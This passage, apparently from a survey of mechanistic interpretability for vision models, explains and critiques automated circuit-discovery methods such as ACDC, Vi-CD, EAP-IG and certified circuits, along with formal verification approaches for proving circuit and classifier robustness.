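Gradient-based tracing gives only weak evidence for the links between features. Researchers can test more directly whether a connection matters by cutting it and watching the output. If the output hardly changes, they leave the connection cut and try the next one. The remaining connections form the circuit. A computer can run this whole procedure before anyone has labeled the features.

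### Pruning convolutional networks

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, the study that separated an arc detector into subcircuits, was an early attempt to automate this in vision. Its method scores each grid of weights between two channels by multiplying the signal passing through it by the target neuron's gradient with respect to that signal, then removes the lowest-scoring grids. This avoids testing every cut. In AlexNet, 12,864 grids lead to one neuron in the third layer. With only 13 left, the neuron's responses to 2,000 pictures still correlated highly with the original responses. The remaining circuit mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the neuron's visualization suggests something far more complicated. Pruning this heavily changed other neurons' responses much more.

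Their method also gives some of the best evidence on mixed neurons. One neuron in a version of AlexNet responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. The researchers pruned the network once using only the terrier pictures and once using only the cylinders. As they removed more grids, each circuit kept responding to its own pictures long after it had stopped responding to the others. The two circuits shared most of their first layer and diverged after that. When the researchers instead divided the same pictures at random, the two circuits were nearly identical. So the neuron probably combines two detectors, as superposition predicts, rather than responding to some hidden property that terriers and cylinders share.

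Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, selected neurons instead of connections. Their method, cross-layer attribution, picks a fixed number of neurons in each layer: those with the strongest gradient-based links to the neurons already picked in neighbouring layers. It sweeps back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. Given 100 photographs of cars, it found every neuron in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1, as well as other car neurons.

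Rajaram and colleagues also used 50 pictures to find neurons that CLIP uses to read text. On pictures of red and green traffic lights with the opposite colour written on them, CLIP identified the colour of the light with 3 percent accuracy. Removing the text circuit raised this to 87 percent. The effect is large, but the test had only two possible answers and a small set of pictures. The researchers say the main limitation of their method is that it uses a fixed number of neurons per layer, while a concept may need many neurons in one layer and few in the next.

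### Testing every connection in a transformer

The standard algorithm for cutting connections one at a time comes from work on language models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) calls it ACDC and tests it on GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections. The test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

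*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the algorithm to vision transformers under the name Vi-CD. The components are attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each component's input is the sum of contributions from the picture and all earlier components, and each contribution counts as one connection. A researcher can therefore change what one head sends to one MLP without changing what it sends elsewhere.

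A cut connection still has to carry something, and setting it to zero can put the network into a state that no picture would cause. Vi-CD uses a second picture instead. For each class, the team took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and paired each with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. A cut connection carries the value from the copy. If $x$ is the photograph and $\tilde x$ the copy, component $v$ receives

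$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\Big)$$

where $r_u$ is what component $u$ writes, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ is intact and 0 if it is cut. The value $r_u(x)$ has to come from the current run, in which earlier cuts may already have changed it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, make this explicit for the same calculation in language models. If the value came from an untouched run, cutting a connection between two middle components could never affect the score.

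A made-up network with four connections illustrates the procedure. One head detects stripes and outputs $S = 4$ on a photograph of a zebra and 0 on the copy. Another detects grass and outputs $G = 2$ on both, since the grass is still there. An MLP computes $M=\max(0,\,S+G-3)$, and the score for "zebra" is $2M+0.1S$. On the photograph, $M$ is 3 and the score is 6.4. On the copy, both are 0. The algorithm works backwards from the output and cuts any connection if doing so lowers the score by less than a threshold, here 0.5.

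| Connection tested | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP to score | 6.4 | 0.4 | Keep |
| Stripes to score | 6.4 | 6.0 | Cut |
| Stripes to MLP | 6.0 | 0.0 | Keep |
| Grass to MLP | 6.0 | 6.0 | Cut |

The remaining circuit runs from stripes through the MLP to the score and preserves 6.0 of the original 6.4.

Testing every connection in a real network takes many more runs. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads, as ViT-B does. Vi-CD reduces the number by giving all the heads in a block one shared input, although each head still sends its output separately. This leaves 2,041 connections in ViT-B, counting the types that Żukowska and colleagues list. Because the input is shared, the circuit shows which head sent a signal but not which of the 12 heads in a later block used it.

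### Ten times fewer connections than EAP-IG

On an ImageNet-trained ViT-B, circuits with about 200 connections, fewer than 10 percent of the total, classified pictures of their own class with nearly full accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. The team compared it with two faster methods from language model research, adapted to the same simplified network.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of each cut from a gradient:

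$$\text{effect}(u\to v)\approx\big(r_u(\tilde x)-r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all connections at once, but a gradient taken at one point can mislead, as in the earlier example of $d=\max(0,\,0.5u-2)$, where the slope at $u=5$ predicted a drop of 2.5 instead of 0.5. EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. With slopes taken at $u$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 0.1 and the predicted drop is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is correct.

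EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD to reach similar accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than random cutting on ViT-B. Vi-CD has an advantage because it tests each connection with all the earlier cuts in place. The other two methods score each connection in the intact network, so their scores don't reflect how one cut can make another connection more important.

*Readout is not Recovery* (2026) gives another reason to distrust EAP on pictures. It applied EAP to a vision-language model that had to locate partly covered objects. Intervening on the connections that EAP ranked highest lowered the detection score by 0.063, while intervening on a random set lowered it by 0.134. Only 27 pictures met the criteria for scoring, but a useful ranking should have lowered the score more than the random set did.

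### What the accuracy figure leaves out

The 90 percent of connections outside a Vi-CD circuit stay active and carry whatever they would carry on the copy, including everything the network computes about the background. The circuit's 200 connections are therefore enough to turn a scene without a zebra into one with a zebra, but they are not a complete zebra classifier.

The accuracy figure also doesn't count false alarms, because Żukowska and colleagues measure a class circuit's faithfulness only on pictures of that class. A circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would get a perfect score. The cutting rule may even tend to produce such circuits, because keeping the zebra score high doesn't require the connections that lower it. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC systematically missed components that work against the answer. Such components may stop the model from labelling a striped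 sofa as a zebra.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, did count false alarms. They pruned AlexNet separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, replaced the class's score with the one from the pruned network, and subtracted the share of false alarms from the share of correct answers. Their circuits retained 90.9 percent of the full network's accuracy but needed roughly half of its weights. This shows that Vi-CD's figure of "under 10 percent" depends partly on what the circuit has to get right. Vi-CD's circuits wouldn't necessarily grow fivefold under the same scoring, though, because the networks, the units and the pruning methods all differ.

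The Vi-CD paper partly checks whether a class's circuit gives the same answer to every picture. It merges the circuits of two classes and tests the result on pictures of both, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available as answers. If the church circuit answered "church" to everything, the merged circuit should misclassify many pictures of the other class. The paper reports that merged circuits can tell the two classes apart without further training. However, its ten classes include fish, churches, parachutes and petrol pumps, which are hard to confuse. Running the zebra circuit on horses, or one corgi breed's circuit on the other, would be a better test and would take little extra computing.

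### The missing background

In the made-up network, the algorithm cut the connection from grass because grass appears in both pictures. But the network relies heavily on grass. Without it, $M$ would be 1 and the zebra score would fall from 6.4 to 2.4. Anyone who read only the final circuit would conclude that the network recognises zebras by their stripes, and would not expect it to miss a zebra in a car park, where there is no grass.

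Żukowska and colleagues leave out the background intentionally, because they want the circuits to describe how the model recognises the object. They point out that connections carrying background information show no difference between the two pictures. An auditor, however, usually wants to know whether the model relies on the background. If a model identifies fish by the fishermen's fingers, its fish circuit would omit the fingers, since painting out the fish leaves the hands in place. The painted-out copies come from *ForAug* (2025), a collection whose selection rules also favour backgrounds that don't support the correct label, so it may contain fewer of the pictures in which a shortcut is strongest.

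Both models could well have such shortcuts. Murata and Hotta (2026) note in *SVD-ViT* that vision transformers have no explicit mechanism for separating an object from its surroundings and may learn to use unnecessary background features. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found that CLIP-style training seems to make models less sensitive to the foreground relative to the background.

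An auditor could easily change the copy by painting out everything except the object, then run the algorithm again, which would favour connections that carry the background. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a cruder method that adds strong noise to all the visual vectors, destroying object and background together. The algorithm can still find connections that carry shortcuts this way, but it can't separate them from those that carry legitimate evidence, and the noise puts the network in a state that ordinary photographs don't produce.

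Researchers test something different with each choice of copy, so a reader can learn little from a circuit without knowing which copy they used. Conmy and colleagues found that results in language models depended strongly on this choice. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids altered inputs by looking for gradient directions that several paraphrases of a prompt share. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a paraphrase, although different pictures of the same object might work.

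### Steering CLIP away from written words

The most practical test of Vi-CD concerns typographic attacks, in which writing on a picture changes CLIP's answer. The team reversed the roles of the two pictures, so the one with text supplied the values for intact connections and the same picture without text supplied the values for cut ones. The surviving circuit therefore consists of the connections through which the text changes the answer.

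Instead of disabling these connections completely, the team removed one direction from what their senders write. For each sender, they averaged the difference between its normalised output with text and without it, which gives a vector $v$. When the model runs, they replace the sender's output $h$ at each tile with

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is (1, 0), $h$ is (3, 2) and $\alpha$ is 1, the result is (0, 2). An output of (−3, 2) stays as it is, because it points away from the text direction. The table gives percentages for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, before and after steering.

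| Type of text | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 39.1 → 2.8 |
| Many small words | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 39.4 → 1.6 |
| Words along the border | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 39.5 → 3.1 |

The last column is less informative than it looks because the team chose the strength at which attack success had fallen by 90 percent, which guaranteed a large drop as long as some strength achieved it. The experiment measured how much ordinary accuracy was lost in achieving that drop. The loss was just over one point for the first two types of text and about seven points for text along the border.

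Stopping the attack also doesn't fully restore the right answer. With one large word, steering recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 points of accuracy lost to the text, or about 69 percent. Dyslexify recovered a similar share, 72 percent, in its own test on ViT-B, without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures. The pictures and texts differed, so this comparison is rough. Żukowska and colleagues compare their circuits with random sets of connections, but not with Dyslexify or with blurring the text. Their results cover only the 13 attack words they used to build circuits, and an attacker can choose others.

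As a control, the team steered an equal number of random connections outside the circuit. This did not reduce attack success until the model's general accuracy had collapsed, and in some settings it made the attacks more successful, so the algorithm did find connections that carry the text. Steering the circuit worked even when the team limited it to early blocks, though Hufe and colleagues had found that information about the word reached CLIP's classification vector mostly in the second half of the network. These results are compatible because Vi-CD's steering also changes the vectors of the tiles, where the text must be present before any head can pass it on.

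In another experiment, the random controls did better. RoCOCO is a benchmark that inserts words such as weapon names into captions and measures how often a model matches the altered captions to harmless pictures. Steering with circuits for "rifle", "assault rifle" and "revolver" lowered the rate from 11.7 percent to between 4.9 and 5.7 percent, without harming the model's overall ability to find the right caption. Steering with random connections lowered it to about 9 percent, so roughly two fifths of the improvement came from disturbing the network, regardless of which connections were chosen.

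### Different runs find different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each of ten classes, with a fresh sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections have 150 in common, and each has 50 that the other lacks. In both models, most connections from attention heads to later attention blocks or MLPs appeared in fewer than half of the runs. Attention heads are the only components that move information between tiles, so the circuits are least reliable in showing how the model combines information from different parts of the image.

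The team attributes the differences to redundancy in the network. Suppose two heads both send an MLP a signal that stripes are present, and either signal is enough. When the algorithm cuts the first connection, the score doesn't change, so it discards that connection. When it then cuts the second, the score drops sharply, so it keeps that one. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first instead. ACDC's results changed with the order of testing in at least one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Even with a fixed order, a different sample of photographs can move a borderline connection across the threshold, which can change which later connections seem necessary.

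But redundancy is probably not the whole explanation. Agreement between runs rose steadily as the team increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, so some of the disagreement comes from having too few photographs. A direct test of redundancy would take two circuits for the same class and cut the connections unique to each in the full network, first separately and then together. If the circuits are redundant, cutting either set alone should do little harm, while cutting both should do a lot.

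If redundancy is the main cause, a single circuit describes one sufficient route to the label, and disabling it may leave another route working. The team suggests treating the output as a distribution over plausible circuits. An auditor could then report how often each connection appeared instead of presenting one diagram. (Two members of the team have also worked on circuits with provable stability, but these consist of neurons, not connections.)

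Changing the method can change the circuit more than changing the photographs does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with another fast method in language models and found that their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits of other tasks did. The circuits mostly contained components that the model needs for almost everything.

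Vi-CD's circuits look more specific. The circuit for the Pembroke corgi shares more connections with the Cardigan corgi's circuit than with the revolver's. The revolver's circuit resembles those for rifles. This shows that similar classes have similar circuits, but not that each circuit matters mainly for its own class. Establishing that would require disabling the corgi circuit and checking whether the model still recognises revolvers, as Li and Subramani did with their tasks.

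### Connections without labels

A Vi-CD circuit might include a connection from the fourth head of block 3 to the MLP of block 8. In ViT-B that connection carries 768 numbers for every tile, and the circuit doesn't show whether they represent stripes, grass or the position of an edge. The receiving MLP contains 3,072 neurons, which the method treats as a single component. The residual replacement model's circuits do identify features, but they leave out the heads and MLPs that compute them. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining connections with an analysis of individual neurons. Until someone does, Vi-CD circuits can show where to intervene, but a person can't predict from them what the model will do with an unfamiliar picture.

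The amount of computing required also limits who could use the method. Vi-CD has to test every connection at least once, so one circuit for ViT-B takes about 2,041 × 128, or 261,000, forward passes of single pictures. Finding circuits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take as many passes as going through the whole training set 200 times, or 4,000 times with 20 repetitions to check their stability. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), ACDC often needed hours to find one circuit in a language model, while EAP was far faster.

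The number of connections grows with the square of the number of blocks. ViT-bigG, the largest model on which Hufe and colleagues tested Dyslexify, has 48 blocks of 16 heads, which gives about 40,000 connections even after the merging. Testing each connection takes a forward pass, which requires much more compute in a model this large.

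## What can be proved about a circuit

The circuits described so far are based on samples of images. Vi-CD's circuits, for instance, changed when Żukowska and colleagues sampled new photographs of the same class. Two papers from 2026 replace part of this evidence with proofs. *Certified Circuits* proves that a method will choose the same components as long as edits to the set of example images stay within a certain limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's across a small region of inputs. Neither proof shows what the components represent.

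### A thousand votes on each component

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from any method that takes example pictures of a class and returns a list of components. They run it 1,000 times, each time deleting every picture with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and count how often the method selects each component. If $p_u$ is the share of runs that select component $u$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95, then

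$$u \text{ is }\begin{cases}\text{in} & \text{if } p_u>\tau\\ \text{out} & \text{if } 1-p_u>\tau\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only the components that are "in" form the certified circuit. The theorem concerns edits to the collection, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a picture. With 99.9 percent confidence, the "in" and "out" decisions hold for every collection within $r$ edits of the original, where

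$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

Edits can't affect a run that deletes all the edited pictures. With $r$ edits, this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula for the radius.

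With $\tau=0.95$ and a deletion probability of 0.9, the ratio is 5.67, so $r=5$. With a deletion probability of 0.5, the ratio is 0.86, so $r=0$ and the guarantee covers no edits. Deleting more pictures gives a larger radius but leaves the method fewer to use, and at 0.9 an average run keeps only five of 50. For vision, the team mostly used 0.6, which leaves 20 pictures on average and gives $r=1$.

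Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that the certified decisions don't change within the radius, but their proof establishes only that each certified component keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose a method always selects a certain neuron unless one odd picture is in the sample. In a collection without that picture, the neuron gets every vote. If someone swaps the picture in, 40 percent of the runs will include it and the neuron's share will fall to 60 percent. That is still a majority, but a second auditor using the same 0.95 threshold would class the neuron as undecided and leave it out of the circuit. An edit could also bring in components that were undecided before, since the guarantee doesn't cover them.

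### Circuits that outscore the whole network

The team tested the method on ResNet-101, choosing among 3,840 channels at the ends of its four main stages. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they used 50 pictures and a simple base method that keeps the channels most relevant to the class. They set all other channels to zero and measured accuracy on ImageNet and on four collections of unusual pictures. The table gives percentages.

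| Pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70 → 34 |
| OOD-CV (odd settings and poses) | 20 | 73 | 93 | 40 → 27 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40 → 34 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57 | 72 | 92 | 70 → 42 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 | 70 → 42 |

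With two thirds of the network's channels deleted, the circuits recognised 94 percent of the pictures in ImageNet-A, compared with 7 percent for the full network. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so these figures, like Vi-CD's, don't count false alarms. Removing the channels that support other classes helps the class's own label to win, and the team attributes the lower accuracy of large circuits partly to competing features.

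The paper describes the pictures in ImageNet-O as showing objects that belong to none of ImageNet's categories, so every label the network can give them is wrong. The score of 98 percent presumably measures how often the circuit gives a picture the same label that ImageNet-O files it under, which would make the score a false alarm rate.

The gains also depend on the base method and the architecture. When the team ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy only from 80 to 82 percent on ImageNet, and from 20 to 36 percent on ImageNet-A. On ViT-B/16, where the components were 9,216 MLP outputs, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed by no more than about two points on all five collections.

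The evidence for stability is better. In 40 repetitions with different random deletions, the certified circuits for a class overlapped by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD. However, these repetitions all started from the same 50 pictures, while each Vi-CD run drew a fresh sample. The certificate allows only one edit, and replacing all 50 pictures would take 50. With 1,000 pictures per class, the team reached a radius of 59 edits, only about 6 percent of the collection, and still beat the ordinary circuits' accuracy.

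Certification needs little extra computing here. It takes 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 for a single run. The base method scores each picture separately, so the team could store the scores and reuse them in all 1,000 runs. Vi-CD couldn't use this shortcut because it tests each cut with the earlier cuts in place. Certifying one of its circuits this way would take about 100 million forward passes.

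### A stable component can still be a shortcut

In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard such undecided components as spurious and conclude that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts".

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. If nearly every photograph of a fish includes a fisherman's fingers, a method that selects a finger channel will do so in nearly every run, and the channel will get a certificate. The vote keeps any cue that matters in almost all of the pictures, whether or not it belongs to the object, and removes only cues that matter in some of them.

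The wrist channels also remain in the network when the circuit leaves them out, and they may still push a picture of a bare wrist towards "digital watch". An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore read the list of undecided components as carefully as the circuit.

### Agreement across a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about the circuit's output instead. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's score for the correct class on input $z$, and $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ the circuit's score when the components outside it have the fixed values $\alpha$, such as zero. A circuit is *input-robust* around a picture $x$ if

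$$|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ whose pixels are all within } \varepsilon \text{ of those in } x$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference between the two scores. *Patching robustness* keeps the picture fixed and varies the replacement values:

$$|f_C(x\mid\alpha)-f_G(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } \alpha \text{ that some input in the region produces}$$

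This addresses a weakness of Vi-CD and similar methods, whose results depend on which altered picture supplies the values for the parts they cut. But it does so only for replacement values from a small region around a picture, and a copy with the object painted out would normally lie far outside that region.

A made-up example with one-pixel pictures shows why a sampled test can miss a disagreement. Suppose the network computes $f_G(x)=2x+20\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value, and the circuit keeps only $2x$. At $x=0.5$ both give 1, so a test on that picture alone would show no disagreement. At $x=0.6$ the network gives 3.2 and the circuit gives 1.2.

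A *verifier* is a program that checks such a property for all inputs in a region at once by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $x-0.5$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its positive part between 0 and 0.1, and the missing term between 0 and 2. This proves that the circuit is input-robust for a tolerance of 2. For a tolerance of 1, the input 0.6 is a counterexample.

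Ranges can also be too wide. If a network adds a neuron's output and then subtracts it again, the total is always zero, but treating the two terms separately gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1. Hadad and colleagues use alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that narrows the ranges by tracking how each value depends on the input. If the ranges are still too wide, it splits the problem into cases. In this example, the neuron is off when $x$ is below 0.5, and when $x$ is above 0.5 its output is $x-0.5$ and the two terms cancel. Each further neuron can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

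Verifiers take a single network as input, so the team joins two into one. For input robustness, the full network and a copy with only the circuit active receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their scores can differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the fixed picture while the full network receives a variable one and supplies the activations for the parts outside the circuit.

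### Four meanings of "minimal"

People generally find a small circuit easier to read, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. The paper explains them with a toy network that reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

Equal terms cancel, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output on all four inputs.

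| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

(The paper gives $v_1$ to $v_5$ as its quasi-minimal example. Removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so they are locally minimal too, and the full set of six shows the difference better.)

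An algorithm that removes one component at a time can get stuck at the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, because it never tries removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since $v_1$ alone is faithful but $v_1, v_2$ is not. When circuits must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the property holds under certain conditions. One condition, which ordinary networks may not meet, is that any mixture of activations from two inputs in the region also occurs on some single input there.

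Even a proof of the strongest kind of minimality doesn't rule out the redundancy that may explain the differences between Vi-CD's runs. $v_1$ and the pair $v_2, v_4$ each compute the right answer on every input, but the smallest circuit includes only one of them.

### Small networks and very small changes

The team tested four networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway (TaxiNet). The team trained the MNIST network and took the other three from earlier studies. Each circuit covers a batch of three pictures. For comparison, the team also ran the same search but checked only the three pictures themselves, then used the verifier to see whether the resulting circuits were input-robust.

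| Task | Components in network | Pixel change $\varepsilon$ | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled → proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

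All the circuits found with the verifier passed, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger. The sampled search took well under a second. These percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

The sampled circuits' failures look alarming because the changes that cause them are so small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004. The region used for traffic signs is therefore too small to contain any other picture such a file could store. The circuits probably fail because the search keeps removing components until the difference in scores is just under the limit, so almost any change pushes it over.

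The results also depend on the choice of test. When the test required only that the winning digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the sampled MNIST circuits passed. Under this test, the proved circuits had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

Proving a circuit over a larger region of inputs means keeping more of the network. With a pixel change of 0.05 on MNIST, the proved circuits contained 29 of the 34 neurons on average. In the patching experiments, 33 to 63 percent of the ordinary circuits passed, depending on the task and on whether the team had replaced the removed parts with zeros or averages. The proved CIFAR-10 circuits took 90 minutes each and kept 66 of 72 filters. The ordinary ones were just as large because the team had set a strict tolerance.

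These networks are much smaller than the ones in use. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass through the 3,840 channels that Anani and colleagues considered in ResNet-101 would take 44 hours for three pictures. Each check on a network that large would take much longer than 41 seconds, if it finished at all. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

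### Verification without a circuit

The usual task of verifiers, which were not designed for circuits, is to prove that a network's label for one picture can't change when each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, or to find such a change that alters the label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN came first among 13 tools. The benchmarks included vision transformers and VGG-16, a convolutional network much larger than those in the circuit experiments.

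These proofs also need checking, as the competition's rules show. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains ten for a correct one. The organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the permitted region, because this tolerance could have let two contradictory answers both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still decide borderline cases, since many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them when running it.

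Developers can prove stability for much larger networks if they build it into the design. If a network's score never changes by more than $K$ times the distance its input moves, and the correct label leads by a margin $m$ in a two-class problem, then the label is safe within a distance of

$$\frac{m}{K}$$

With $K=1$ and a margin of 0.6, no change to the image smaller than 0.6 can alter the label, where the size of a change is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixels. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters while keeping $K$ at 1. They used operations that preserve or shrink distances, and had to give up attention and ordinary convolutions.

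*Randomized smoothing* also works with existing networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the network's answers, much as Anani and colleagues vote over random subsets of pictures. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, the smoothed classifier's output changes gradually as the picture changes, whatever network it is built on. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, and a user can only estimate the vote, which takes many runs of the network.

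None of these proofs requires knowing what any neuron does. A developer who only needs a label to withstand small pixel changes would do extra work by finding a circuit first, without making the label more robust. But a model that identifies fish by the presence of fingers could pass any of these tests, because changing every pixel slightly doesn't remove the fingers. Proofs about circuits have the same limit because they use the same kind of region.

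### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to use an understanding of how a model works to help prove how well it performs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

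Trying all 16.8 million sequences proves the models' exact accuracy, 99.9 percent on average, and takes about $2^{47}$ operations. The team used the structure they had found to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. An even shorter proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2 percent.

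These guarantees cover every possible input, not just a region around one example. They are also stricter than the faithfulness tests used in vision, because Gross and colleagues assume that whatever they haven't explained takes the values that harm accuracy most. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken a guarantee but can't make it false. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

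The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate these proofs for language models with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_{\ell}$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_{\ell}\le K_{\ell}\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+e_{\ell}$$

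where $K_{\ell}$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an earlier error and $e_{\ell}$ is the new error it introduces. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102, although in practice errors may mostly cancel. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

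Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to autoencoders and transcoders for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and tested which of the 20 most active features were certain to remain in the top 20. For an autoencoder on GPT-2, they could guarantee this for only two or three features, even after retraining it for the purpose. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the mildest rewordings. The verifiers also couldn't handle the full model, so they checked each layer separately.

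Nobody appears to have published a compact proof for an image classifier. One reason is the size of these networks. Another is that a proof about all inputs needs an exact definition of them, such as "all sequences of four numbers", and no formula describes all photographs of zebras. Researchers could use a fixed collection of photographs instead, but then they could get the network's exact accuracy without a proof, by running it on the collection.

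Drawn curves might be a better place to start. A few numbers, such as radius, orientation and brightness, define each drawing, and only a few layers lie between the pixels and InceptionV1's curve detectors. A verifier could prove that neuron 3b:379 fires for every curve within a stated range, or find the exceptions. It would probably find some, since Cammarata's team saw the neuron's response change sharply with orientation shifts too small for a person to notice.

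## Whether inspecting the parts finds real faults

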